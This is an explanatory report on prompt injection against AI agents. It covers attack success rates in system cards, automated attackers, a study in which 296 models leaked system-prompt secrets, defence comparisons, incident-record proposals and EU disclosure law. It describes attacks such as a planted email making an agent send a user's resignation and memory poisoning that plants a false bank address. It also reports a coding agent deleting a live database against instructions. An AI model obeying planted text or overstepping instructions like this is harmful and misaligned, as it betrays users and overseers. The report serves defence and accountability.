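A short delay can provide some of the same protection with less work. A company that waited a day before installing routine updates would have avoided the Cline release, which was available for only eight hours. The delay relies on somebody else finding the problem first, so it works best for popular packages and would fail if everyone waited equally long without checking the release. It also postpones urgent fixes. To make exceptions for those safely, a company would need an advisory from a source other than the release's own changelog.

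The most direct check is to compare the files in a new version with those in the previous one. In postmark-mcp, this could have shown a reviewer the new code that sent copies of messages to another address. In the Cline release, the instruction to install OpenClaw would have stood out even more, because a coding agent has no obvious need to install a competitor. The comparison has to use the package that users download, since an attacker can publish one that differs from the project's public code.

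This takes time and skill, especially for agents that change as often as Claude Code. Developers may also compress their code into a form that is hard to read, so a small change in the original can look large in the release. Automatic tools can flag new network addresses, installation steps or requests for credentials, and a person can then judge whether they make sense. For a skill, a comparison would show every changed sentence, but the reviewer would still have to work out what an agent might do after reading it.

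A changelog is still useful for such a comparison because the reviewer can check the files against it. If a release supposedly fixes two display bugs but also adds a new outside address, the reviewer has good reason to stop the update and ask why. Honest developers make this harder when they leave security fixes out of the changelog. Someone comparing Claude Code 2.1.179 with the previous version might have found new plugin-handling code that none of the changelog's nine lines explained. It was a security fix, but the reviewer could not have used the changelog to tell it from an unauthorised change.

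## Model updates: system cards as a record of resistance to malicious prompts

A reviewer who compares the files in two releases can see what changed in the code, but not how readily the model follows malicious prompts. That depends on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, which stay on the vendor's servers for most commercial agents. Users may learn from a changelog that their agent has a newer model, but that line doesn't show how often malicious prompts succeed against it.

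Some developers publish figures on how often malicious prompts succeed in a system card, a document that describes a model's tested abilities, risks and safeguards and is usually released with the model. These figures need careful reading because they can vary widely between tests. In two coding tests that Anthropic published less than six weeks apart, attacks on the same model, Claude Opus 5, succeeded 0.56% of the time in one and 90.93% in the other.

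### Repairs made by training

Developers can often repair an agent by limiting what its tools can do. This works less well for a browser agent, which reads web pages and clicks and types in the user's browser, because the user needs most of the abilities an attacker would want. Developers can still train the model to ignore instructions found in web pages and other data. The training examples contain conflicting instructions from sources of different rank, and the model learns to follow the one from the higher-ranking source. This makes attacks succeed less often but doesn't remove the flaw, because the model only learns a tendency to ignore instructions in data.

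Anthropic was already training models this way in 2024. Its model card for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Willison quotes, describes training on internal sets of prompt injection attacks. It also advises users to limit the model's access to sensitive data and to have a person supervise sensitive tasks. CAISI's tests of a Claude model from the same month showed that users needed this advice.

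### How OpenAI and Anthropic update their browser agents

OpenAI launched Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent, in October 2025. According to Fortune (2025), its safeguards included a system for detecting and blocking attack campaigns, a mode in which the agent works without access to the user's accounts, and another that requires the user to watch the agent on sensitive sites. Users soon posted examples of successful attacks.

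Two months later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described how the company looks for such attacks itself, using a language model it trained to act as the attacker. The attacker proposes a malicious text, a simulator shows how the Atlas agent would respond, and the attacker revises the text before settling on a final version. Unlike outside attackers, it can also read the agent's private reasoning. In one attack it found, a planted email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked only for an out-of-office reply.

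OpenAI trained a new version of the agent's model against these attacks, moved all Atlas users to it and strengthened the surrounding safeguards. As with Microsoft's repair of Copilot, the main change was on the vendor's side. The post gives no success rate before or after the update, so users could not learn how much harder the agent had become to mislead. OpenAI warns that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Its system card for GPT-5.2 contains some prompt injection scores, but VentureBeat points out that the card does not break them down by type of agent or show the effect of repeated attempts.

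Anthropic publishes more. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released on 24 July, reports tests of the company's models in Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product that can control a browser. Professional testers wrote the attacks, and a program checked whether each had worked. Anthropic ran the tests once with no added safeguards and once with auto mode, which combines two safeguards that an attack has to get past. Probes inspect what the agent reads for text that looks like a planted instruction, and a classifier blocks tool calls that look dangerous.

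Google's models appear in Anthropic's cards only in a broader benchmark that does not cover browser agents.

### Browser results for successive Claude models

The table combines three sets of tests. The late-2025 figures come from Anthropic's page on its prompt injection defences, and the September figures from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1. All the 2026 figures are for models that reason before they answer.

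| Published | Attacker and attempts | Model | Success without added safeguards | Success with the strongest safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Adaptive attacker, 100 attempts per environment | Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 1.9% |
| | | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| July 2026 | Professional testers' attacks, 10 attempts in each of 129 environments | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| | | Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% |
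| | | Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 0% |
| | | Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% |
| September 2026 | Professional testers' attacks, 10 attempts in each of 110 environments | Fable 5 | 6.04% | 0.09% |
| | | Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 0% |
| | | Opus 5 | 2.09% | 0% |
| | | Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 0% |

Only figures from the same set of tests are comparable. The attacks, environments and safeguards all differed between the tests of Opus 4.5 and 4.8, so the results don't show that Opus became four times easier to attack. Willison (2025) reports an even earlier figure of 23.6% for Anthropic's Chrome extension in August 2025, from a separate set of 123 test cases.

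The results for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 show how much scores depend on the test. The two are the same underlying model with different safeguards against misuse, yet Mythos 5 scored 29.7% in July and Fable 5 scored 6.04% in September. Fable 5 passes some requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, but that can hardly explain the improvement, because Opus 4.8 did worst in July. The September environments were probably easier, because Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 also scored better in them. Anthropic's testers had developed the September attacks against Opus 4.7 and did not rewrite them for each newer model.

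Within each set, far fewer attempts succeeded with the added safeguards. In July, nearly a third of the attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 alone, and only one succeeded with auto mode. The browser results do not show how often auto mode also stops harmless actions, which users would want to know before relying on it.

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Its system card has a section on prompt injection, according to the contents list in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

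### What a low success rate means over many attempts

An attacker rarely has to stop after one attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 - p)^k. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore:

1 - (1 - p)^k

For p = 1% and 100 attempts, 0.99^100 is about 0.37, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Lowering p to 0.1% reduces that chance to about 10%, but an attacker who can make 1,000 attempts still has about a 63% chance. Sending one malicious email to 1,000 people can count as 1,000 attempts if the attacker doesn't care who the victim is.

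A score of zero calls for the same caution. Opus 5 with auto mode withstood all 1,290 attempts in July, and The Decoder based its headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, on that result. If the attempts were independent, a model with a true failure rate of 0.23% would still withstand all of them about one time in 20. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have roughly a one in five chance of succeeding at least once.

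The attempts were not independent. 31.5% of attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded, so with ten attempts per environment the formula predicts at least one success in about 126 of the 129 environments, but only 81 had one. For Opus 5, the formula predicts about 40 environments, but only 11 had a success. Some environments were easy to attack and others very hard, so repeating an attack in a hard one achieved little. When attacks are fixed in advance, a formula based on the average success rate can therefore overstate the danger.

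An adaptive attacker creates the opposite error, because it learns from each failure and its later attempts are more likely to succeed. The chance of at least one success is then 1 - (1 - p₁)(1 - p₂)...(1 - pₖ), where each p is the chance of success on that attempt, given that all the earlier ones failed. If the first 50 attempts each have a 0.1% chance, and the attacker then finds an approach with a 5% chance per attempt, the total chance after 100 attempts is about 93%. An estimate based only on the early attempts would have been about 10%.

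The coding tests of Opus 5 show how much the attacker's skill can matter. In these tests, Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan, made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios.

| Test of Opus 5 | Success without probes | Success with probes |
|---|---|---|
| July, original attacker | 0.56% | 0.18% |
| September, original attacker | 2.68% | 0.39% |
| September, stronger attacker | 90.93% | 18.21% |

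The stronger attacker had trained longer and on more varied attacks. It succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios, even with the probes on. Anthropic considers the test unrealistically hard because the attacker had practised on the same scenarios, and real attackers don't usually know their target so well. That is a fair reason not to expect 91% in practice. But the July figure was also specific to one attacker, so readers couldn't tell from it how far the rate could rise against a better one.

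The two results for the original attacker differ because the test changed. In September, Anthropic left on the safeguards that pass some requests to Opus 4.8, and that older model answered 57% of the requests meant for Opus 5.

Gray Swan also found that some tests in earlier cards had included the reasoning step when they should have run without it. After the correction, the rate for Opus 5 controlling a computer's screen without reasoning rose from 0.39% to 3.57%. Anthropic explained the error in the September card, but anyone who had read only the July card would still have the wrong number.

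### Comparing models from different companies

Gray Swan runs a separate benchmark that includes other companies' models. It covers coding, tool use and control of a computer's screen, and uses attacks from public competitions that had worked against several models. In the July version, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the September version, the rate was 1.0% for Fable 5.1, and the lowest rate for another company's model was 9.2%, for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash.

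These figures support Anthropic's claim that its models are harder to mislead, though they come from the company that benefits from the comparison. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without safeguards specific to prompt injection, while the other companies' public services may have had some. Models that competitors had attacked directly tend to do worse, so Anthropic left them out of the September results.

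The two versions of the benchmark are not comparable either. Gray Swan expanded it from 28 scenarios to 37 and from 1,130 attacks to 1,804. Opus 5's score rose from 2.0% to 4.8%, although Anthropic had announced no change to the model.

### Nevan: 296 of 363 models leaked a secret

System cards cover one developer's models at a time. Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, tested a much wider range in a project called Nevan. They took the 6 October 2026 catalogue of OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies, and removed duplicates, leaving 363 models.

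Each model received a system prompt with a random 16-character code and an instruction never to reveal it. The attacker, an AI agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and steered by a researcher, wrote to the model as an ordinary user. A leak counted only if the exact code appeared in a reply.

The attacker obtained the code from 296 models, or 82%. Another 50 did not reveal it, and the researchers could not test the remaining 17. They also obtained the code from four newer models, bringing the total to 300. A single message was enough in at least 272 of those cases. About 2,700 further conversations, mostly with the 50 or so models that had not revealed the code, produced only one more leak. The models that did not reveal it included Claude Opus 5, Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

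A single leak counted against a model, so the study does not show how often each model fails. The code was also meaningless, and a model might protect a customer's medical record more carefully. A failed attack does not prove that a model is safe from other attacks. The attacker was the user and the models had no tools, so Nevan does not measure whether a web page can make a browser agent send out a file. Sonnet 5, for example, leaked its code even though it had the best browser results without safeguards.

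The study's practical advice is to keep secrets out of system prompts altogether. A developer can follow it without knowing which models are weak.

### Nine set-ups against a persistent attacker

In April 2026, Deep, Emmons and colleagues tested whether other safeguards can protect secrets that developers put in a prompt (*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*). Their test chatbot had three secrets in its system prompt. Both the chatbot and the attacker ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its built-in safety filters off. The attacker sent ten messages per round and used the replies to improve the next ten.

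An unprotected chatbot revealed everything almost immediately. The table shows when each of the other eight set-ups first had a severe leak, which usually meant revealing all three secrets.

| Defence | How it works | First severe leak |
|---|---|---|
| Input screening | Fixed rules and a second model block suspicious messages | Round 39 |
| Security rules | The system prompt forbids revealing credentials | Round 49 |
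| Delimiters | Tags mark the user's text as data | Round 84 |
| Ranked instructions | The system prompt declares its own priority | Round 247 |
| Repeated rules | Security rules stand at both ends of the prompt | Round 277 |
| Output filter | Ordinary code blocks replies that contain text from the system prompt | None in 500 rounds |
| All of these together | | None in 500 rounds |
| All except the output filter | | None in 500 rounds |

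The severe leaks came suddenly, after long periods when the attacker got little or nothing. A 200-round test of the ranked instructions would have given a very misleading estimate of p.

Deep and colleagues conclude that only output filtering withstood the attacks. They report no leaks in 15,000 attacks on the two set-ups that included the filter, although the six runs of 5,000 attacks they describe would total 30,000. The result is less surprising than it sounds because the filter blocks replies that contain text from the system prompt, and the researchers counted a leak only when a reply contained such text. Both the filter and the scoring could have missed a secret that the model had encoded, which is how GitHub's secret scanner failed.

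The last row also complicates the claim that every defence relying on the model eventually broke. Without the filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks obtained something despite the combined defences, but none obtained a secret, since the worst leak scored 0.1 on a scale where a single secret was worth 0.3. The imperfect defences did much better together than any one of them did alone.

Six of the seven authors work for Swept AI, which sells security testing, and the paper recommends the company's tools. Its advice to enforce limits in ordinary code is still sound, and is consistent with the LlamaIndex and OpenClaw repairs. But an output filter can look only for secrets that the developer knows in advance. It would not detect the payroll file in Maria's mailbox unless someone had specified what to look for, and it would have to check outgoing email as well as replies.

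The researchers also tested three models with their normal safety settings and no extra defence, and all three leaked every secret. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 did so within 10 rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took up to 300 rounds to reach its worst result. Each model also acted as its own attacker, so Claude may have lasted longer partly because it was a weaker attacker.

### Can an update make an agent easier to mislead?

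In Anthropic's tests, a newer model is usually harder to mislead than its direct predecessor. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 in every type of test in the July card. But a newer model can be easier to mislead than an older one it doesn't directly succeed. If a company had switched its browser agent from Sonnet 5 to the newer and more capable Opus 5, the attack success rate without added safeguards would have risen from 0.93% to 3.70%.

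OpenAI's models show a clearer reversal. On Gray Swan's July benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0%, about the same as GPT-5.5's 20.8%, but GPT-5.6 Luna, a less capable version, scored 43.9%. A developer who replaced GPT-5.5 with Luna would have had a newer model that was about twice as easy to attack on this test. In the Nevan study, GPT-5 did not leak its secret, GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 did, and GPT-5.5 did not. The February version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Plus did not leak the secret, but the April version did. Any one of these results could be luck, since a single reply decided whether a model had leaked.

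A safeguard against one danger can weaken protection against another. Fable 5.1's classifiers look for requests related to hacking or biological weapons and pass many of them to older models. In the coding test with the original Shade attacker, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests meant for Fable 5.1. Attacks succeeded in 9.77% of those cases and in none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered. Against the stronger attacker, attacks again succeeded only when the older model answered.

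This does not prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the attacks it never received, because the requests it answered may have contained milder ones, but it does mean that users can get less protection than the model's name suggests. The switch should be much rarer in ordinary work. When Anthropic launched the previous version, it estimated in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. The rate could be higher for an agent under attack, because malicious text may itself trigger the classifier. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

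### What a user could learn from the record

The cards give people who use Claude in a browser a reason to turn on auto mode, which mattered more in these tests than the choice of model. The risk of leaving it off is harder to determine. Claude Cowork always runs the probes, even without auto mode, but Anthropic tested the browser agent only with no safeguards or with auto mode, so the cards give no browser figure for Cowork with the probes alone.

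For a company that builds its own agent on a Claude model, the figures without added safeguards are more relevant, but the company's tools and data will differ from those in the tests. MITRE advises repeating such tests after a change of model, and the cards suggest also repeating them after a change to the reasoning setting or the safeguards.

Users also have to know that the figures exist. Willison (2026) quotes Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, as saying that the prompt injection results for Opus 5 excited him more than its other scores but were "a bit buried in the system card". They start on about page 72 of more than 190. Many agents have no system card, so their users may have no such figures to consult.

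Success rates also don't help users find out whether an attack has already worked. OpenAI's post about Atlas describes an attack that could send email in the user's name, but doesn't give the date when the older model stopped running. Someone who had used the agent that autumn would have had to check their sent mail without knowing the last date they needed to check.

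## Proposals for recording changes and incidents in agents

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) examined 30 agents and found that only four had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. For 25 agents, the developers disclosed no results from internal safety tests. Researchers have proposed measures to fill such gaps, including change logs for every model version, detailed incident reports and identifiers for running agents. From December 2027, EU law will also require many software makers to tell the public about the vulnerabilities they fix.

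### What developers publish now

Staufer and colleagues relied on public information available by the end of 2025 and on correspondence with developers. They did not test the agents. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four agents. The companies may therefore have some of the missing test results internally, where customers cannot use them.

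The Index lists known security incidents or concerns for eight agents, including Claude Code, Copilot Studio and the browser Perplexity Comet. The University of Cambridge's February 2026 announcement, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, gave the number as five, but the later version of the paper names all eight. The other agents may also have had problems. The developers of 18 agents ran a reward or disclosure programme for vulnerabilities, and a company can pay for a report without publishing anything, as happened with the coding agents on GitHub.

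The Index records whether information exists, not whether it is complete. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety categories, yet its users never got an advisory about the second sandbox repair.

### What an investigator would need to know

Ezell and colleagues start from how aviation and other dangerous industries investigate accidents. They divide the causes of an agent incident into three types and identify the records that could reveal each.

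| Type of cause | Examples | Useful records |
|---|---|---|
| System | Training data, learning methods, system prompt, harness | Change logs, technical documentation, logs from parts of the harness |
| Contextual | An unclear request, a malicious web page, a tool with too much access | User requests, outside text, tool versions and settings |
| Cognitive | Overlooking or misreading text, choosing the wrong action | The model's written reasoning, its answers and its actions |

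Here, "cognitive" refers to errors that an observer can see in the agent's behaviour, and does not imply a human-like mind. The agent's written reasoning can help with all three types, although it does not always reflect how the model reached its answer.

Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep a change log for each new model version. It would cover the training data, feedback and learning methods used for the update, and any changes to the harness and other components. The training details can help investigators find the cause of an incident. On 25 April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company suspected that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial, had combined to cause the problem. An investigator with a list of those changes could test them separately and together.

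A log that covers only training would miss incidents with other causes. In May 2025, somebody modified the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok, which then brought up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. An investigator would have needed a history of the system prompt as well to trace the fault. *Recursive Governance* (2026), a proposal aimed at financial institutions, would treat every edit to a system prompt as a change of model. The institution would register a hash of each approved prompt and suspend the agent if the prompt in use did not match.

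Ezell and colleagues propose that developers keep change logs and share them with investigators on request, but do not ask developers to publish them. An incident report would name the exact model and system version and link to any public documentation. These measures would help a regulator more than an ordinary customer, who would still depend on release notes and advisories.

### What a change log could reveal about EchoLeak

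Public accounts of EchoLeak, the leak from Microsoft 365 Copilot through an unopened email, identify at least one cause of each type. Copilot's harness did not block the malicious text or the harmful output, and an attacker could put that text in a mailbox that Copilot searched. The model either failed to recognise the text as an attack or recognised it and complied anyway. Ezell and colleagues could not tell which without the model's reasoning and a log of its inputs and outputs.

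They also list the change logs for Copilot's defences and for Microsoft's repair among the records an investigator needs. An investigator could use those logs to find out when the flaw appeared and whether an earlier update had weakened a defence. The entry for the repair would show whether Microsoft had trained a classifier to recognise this particular email or had made a more lasting fix by changing which outside text could reach the model.

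A change log would not show whether anyone had used the flaw. Investigators need activity logs for that, and companies often delete them quickly. In 2025 Anthropic normally kept users' inputs and the model's outputs for 30 days, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. If Copilot's logs had been kept for only 30 days, a customer who learned of EchoLeak on 11 June could have checked activity only as far back as 12 May, although Aim Labs had reported the flaw in January. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs for longer when an agent does riskier work, such as making purchases from a user's account.

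### Recording memory, autonomy and tool use

Pustozerova and colleagues propose a more detailed report for security incidents. Their preliminary list has 17 elements, including several pairs that record what the agent could have done and what it did. For example, a report would list the tools available to the agent, the tools it used, and the details it passed to them. It would also distinguish the autonomy the designers allowed from the autonomy the agent had at the time of the incident.

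In Maria's case, the designers might have intended the assistant to ask before sending any file. If a setting had turned off this confirmation step, the two autonomy entries would differ, and an investigator would know to look at the setting. If the entries matched, the design allowed the leak.

The list also includes everything the agent read from and wrote to its memory, which Ezell and colleagues' proposal does not ask for. Suppose a malicious email in March makes Maria's assistant save a false bank address for a supplier, and the assistant uses that address in October. The October log would show an ordinary payment instruction, and only the March record would show where the address came from. The EU's AI Act requires some logs to be kept for at least six months, which Pustozerova and colleagues point out may be too short for an attack that develops slowly.

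Memory and user-added skills also change an agent between releases, but these changes don't appear in the developer's changelog. *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents* (2026) describes a way to flag risky changes by comparing the old and new files. In 91.2% of 68 pairs of skill versions, the method correctly identified whether an edit had made the agent more or less likely to seek out data. The method could help a user decide which edits to read first, but it is not accurate enough to approve them automatically.

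Pustozerova and colleagues have not decided which of the 17 elements should be mandatory. One element covers the tokens the agent used to log in to other services. A log containing working tokens would be a target for theft, so a report could identify each token by a label and leave out the secret value.

### The Agent Incident Registry

Some of this information is already public but scattered among advisories, blogs, court records and news reports. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) gathered it into 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. They searched 17 types of source, found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates. They required each record to have a retrievable source and an exact supporting quotation.

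One person assigned or settled the initial labels, and a second checked every record. The second reviewer could see those labels, so the check does not measure how often two people would agree independently. The researchers disclose a conflict of interest, since their employer sells security products for agents.

The registry separates events that harmed somebody from demonstrations that harm was possible. EchoLeak counts as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer.

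| How the event became known | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| An attack or attempted attack in normal use | 110 | 92 |
| A failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure of a vulnerability | 199 | 2 |
| A research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

In one of the 92 failures without an attacker, a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a company's live database in July 2025 despite repeated instructions not to change anything. Tests of prompt injection would not predict such a failure. Kumar and colleagues compared the registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents, and found that every InjecAgent case involved an attacker.

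The registry cannot show how often agents fail, because nobody knows how many agents ran without incident. The share of recorded events that involved harm also depends on who publishes. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted, 81 (24%) involved real harm. The largest single source was Embrace The Red, the blog of Johann Rehberger, a researcher who found flaws before criminals used them. None of its 75 records involved real harm, and without them the share rises to 31%.

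Missing information in the registry supports the case for better reports. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources do not establish whether a safeguard worked or failed. Every record lists the access that the agent's tools had as unknown.

### Identifiers for running agents

An incident record is more useful if people can connect it to the agent they are dealing with. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each running agent an identifier with two parts, one for the system and one for the instance, which is roughly one chat session. The company running the agent would assign a new system identifier whenever the underlying model changed or somebody trained it further for a special purpose.

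The identifier would link to the system card and to a database of past incidents involving that system. If one instance had started others, their identifiers would be linked too. Chan and colleagues compare this to an aircraft's tail number, which leads to that aircraft's maintenance and incident history.

Suppose Maria's assistant contacts her bank to arrange a payment. The bank's software could look up the system identifier, find that this version had leaked payment details the month before, and ask Maria to confirm the payment by phone. If the payment turned out to be fraudulent, the bank could give the instance identifier to the company running the assistant, which could use it to find the session in its logs.

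Current products make the first part of the identifier harder to assign. Claude Fable 5.1 passes some requests to older models, so a single session may involve more than one model, and an identifier chosen at the start would not show which one had followed a malicious prompt. Logging the model for each request would help, but the logged name may also be unreliable. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, a November 2026 framework for auditing agents, records both the model name that the researcher requested and the name that the provider reports, because a requested name may not correspond to a stable model.

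The linked documents can also become outdated. By April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating its original system card. An attacker might copy a trusted agent's identifier, although digital signatures could make this difficult. People who run their own agent, such as OpenClaw, have no company to issue it an identifier. If an assistant shows many websites the same identifier, the websites could use it to track the user. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend limited trials, mainly where agents can do a lot of damage, such as in large financial transactions.

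### Version numbers that scanners cannot order

Even without new identifiers, a developer can state the range of versions that have a flaw. To check whether an installed version is in that range, a scanner has to determine which of two versions came first. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that many AI projects number their versions in ways that make this order unclear.

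llama.cpp, a program for running models, uses build numbers such as b7824. A scanner that compared these labels alphabetically would put b10000 before b7824, because 1 comes before 7. If a developer had fixed a flaw in b9000, the scanner would wrongly report b10000 as vulnerable. Other projects release development snapshots with labels such as "2.3.dev". Two different snapshots can have the same label, even if one was made before a fix and the other after it.

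The label "latest" is worse because it refers to whichever version is newest at the time of download. A company that installed "latest" in March and again in June may have two different programs under the same label. Yang and colleagues report that such labels can make scanners miss vulnerable software and raise false alarms.

Conventional version numbers have these problems too. *The Distributed Open-Source Vulnerability Ecosystem* (2026) cautions that a higher number does not always mean safer software, because Linux distributors add fixes to older versions, as Ubuntu did with curl. According to *A Ground-Truth-Based Evaluation of Vulnerability Detection Across Multiple Ecosystems* (2026), scanners may also differ in how they treat a test release such as 1.4.0-alpha.1, and so reach different results from the same advisory.

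Developers could avoid much of this by publishing a hash of each release, as Amazon did for the compromised version of Amazon Q. Hashes do not show the order of releases, so an advisory would need to list the hash of every affected release or link each hash to a date.

Someone still has to work out which releases had the flaw. *Vulnerability-Affected Versions Identification* (2025) tested automatic tools for this task, and the best one found the exact set of affected versions for fewer than half of the vulnerabilities. A developer who knows when the faulty code entered the product can do better, which is another reason to keep a changelog.

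### What EU law will require

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) requires manufacturers to publicly disclose a vulnerability once they have released a security update that fixes it. The disclosure must describe the flaw, its effects and its severity, identify the affected product, and help users deal with the problem. Security updates must also come with advisory messages that explain what users may need to do. Where technically feasible, manufacturers must provide security updates separately from new features, which would help teams that delay Claude Code updates for fear of unwanted changes.

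These duties apply from 11 December 2027. Products already on the market by then are generally exempt unless they undergo a substantial modification. An agent that changes several times a week may well undergo one, but the date of that modification could be disputed.

A narrower duty, which also covers older products, has required manufacturers since 11 September 2026 to report severe security incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting lists deadlines of 24 hours for an early warning and 72 hours for a fuller notification, with a final report later. These reports go to the authorities through a shared platform, so users may never see them. A flaw known only from a researcher's demonstration, such as EchoLeak, would not normally trigger this duty.

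Whether the EU Cyber Resilience Act covers an agent depends largely on where its software runs. The Commission adopted guidance on 27 July 2026, which Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission adopted Guidance on implementation of Cyber Resilience Act* describes as non-binding. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, the guidance includes standalone software such as apps. Another law firm, Orrick, explains in *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) that the Act covers software only if users download, install or otherwise receive it, and that remotely run software regularly falls outside the Act.

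| Kind of agent | Likely position under the Act |
|---|---|
| A commercial agent installed on the user's computer, such as Claude Code | Covered |
| A remote service from the same company that the installed agent needs in order to work | Probably covered as part of the product |
| A model that another company runs for the agent | Probably not part of the product |
| An agent that people use only through a website | Usually outside the Act |
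| A free, open-source agent that its developers do not monetise | Outside the manufacturer's duties |

If this reading is right, Anthropic would have to disclose a repair like the second Claude Code sandbox fix. Microsoft might have no such duty for a leak in the web version of Copilot, and customers would still depend on its voluntary policy. It is less clear whether the duty applies to server-side repairs to a covered product, because it begins when a "security update" becomes available, and the user of a remote service receives nothing to install.

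The Act does not require a CVE or a changelog entry, so a separate advisory could be enough. A vendor might also argue that an agent's tendency to follow malicious text is expected behaviour and therefore not a vulnerability it has to disclose.

The AI Act does not close these gaps, because its duty to report serious incidents depends on harm, such as injury or damage to property. Pustozerova and colleagues conclude that flaws like EchoLeak fall outside this duty unless they cause such harm.

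### Would better records do more harm than good?

Developers reasonably worry that a detailed notice will help attackers target users who have not yet updated, but an attacker can often learn the same thing by comparing the old and new files. The Cyber Resilience Act offers a reasonable compromise: in justified cases, a manufacturer may delay the details until users have had a chance to install the fix. A longer delay can make sense if other companies' products have the same flaw, as with Plugin4Shell.

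Security experts objected more strongly to the draft Act's duty to report exploited vulnerabilities to the authorities within 24 hours. Senior figures at more than 50 organisations signed an open letter against it, according to ITPro's *New EU vulnerability disclosure rules deemed an "unnecessary risk"*. Those vulnerabilities might not have a fix yet, so a leak from a government database could be very damaging. The final Act keeps the 24-hour deadline, though the authority that receives a report can delay passing it on in exceptional circumstances. The letter's concern does not apply to public notices about flaws the developer has already fixed.

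Privacy is a more serious problem for incident logs than for changelogs. A complete log of the leak from Maria's mailbox would contain the payroll file, giving attackers a second place to find it. Pustozerova and colleagues add that an attacker could cause an incident deliberately so that the report would reveal a company's secrets. They recommend fixed categories instead of free text, and different amounts of detail for the public, researchers and courts. Even fixed categories can identify a company if its combination of answers is rare. EU rules on aviation reporting suggest that privacy and disclosure can be balanced, because they make some reports compulsory while removing identities and protecting the people who report.

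None of this justifies leaving security repairs out of a changelog, since a developer can describe a flaw without including anyone's data.

The proposals also differ greatly in the money and work they require. Storing every prompt, tool result and memory change for months is expensive, and somebody has to protect the stored data. A small developer could not easily produce all 17 elements of an incident report. A short public notice takes much less work, because the people who repaired the flaw already know most of what it should contain. It makes sense to require notices for all significant security repairs and reserve full logs for agents that can move money or reach sensitive files.

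### A sample entry

The following entry is an illustration. MailHelper, its flaw and all the details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Release | MailHelper 3.4.2, 19 May 2026. Security fix, high severity |
| Advisory | MH-2026-07, with a hash for each affected release |
| What could happen | A stranger's email could make the agent send the user's files to an outside address without asking |
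| Cause | The agent asked before emailing a new address, but not before sending a calendar invitation with a file attached |
| Role of the model | The attack works only if the model follows the stranger's text. Both models offered in MailHelper did so in tests |
| Affected | Desktop versions 3.2.0 to 3.4.1, and the web version from 6 March to 18 May 2026 |
| Repair | The agent now asks before sending an invitation to a new address |
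| Remaining risk | The model may still follow malicious text, and a user may approve a harmful request |
| What to do | Install 3.4.2 on desktop computers. Check invitations sent since 6 March, and replace any passwords or keys in the attached files |
| Known attacks | None found in the web version's logs, which go back to 19 April. The company has no logs from desktop copies |

The changelog would need only a line or two: "Security: MailHelper now asks before sending calendar invitations to new addresses. Earlier versions could leak files. See MH-2026-07." A team that reads only the changelog would know to investigate and could find the details in the advisory.

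The entry gives dates for the web version, as Amazon's record for Kiro Web did. The line on known attacks also includes how far back the company could look, which Microsoft's entry for EchoLeak did not. The company has not checked the first six weeks, so customers with sensitive files should search their own records for that period.

If MailHelper's developers had only trained the model to ignore such emails, the entry would have to list version 3.4.2 as still affected and give the attack success rates before and after the training, measured in the same test.
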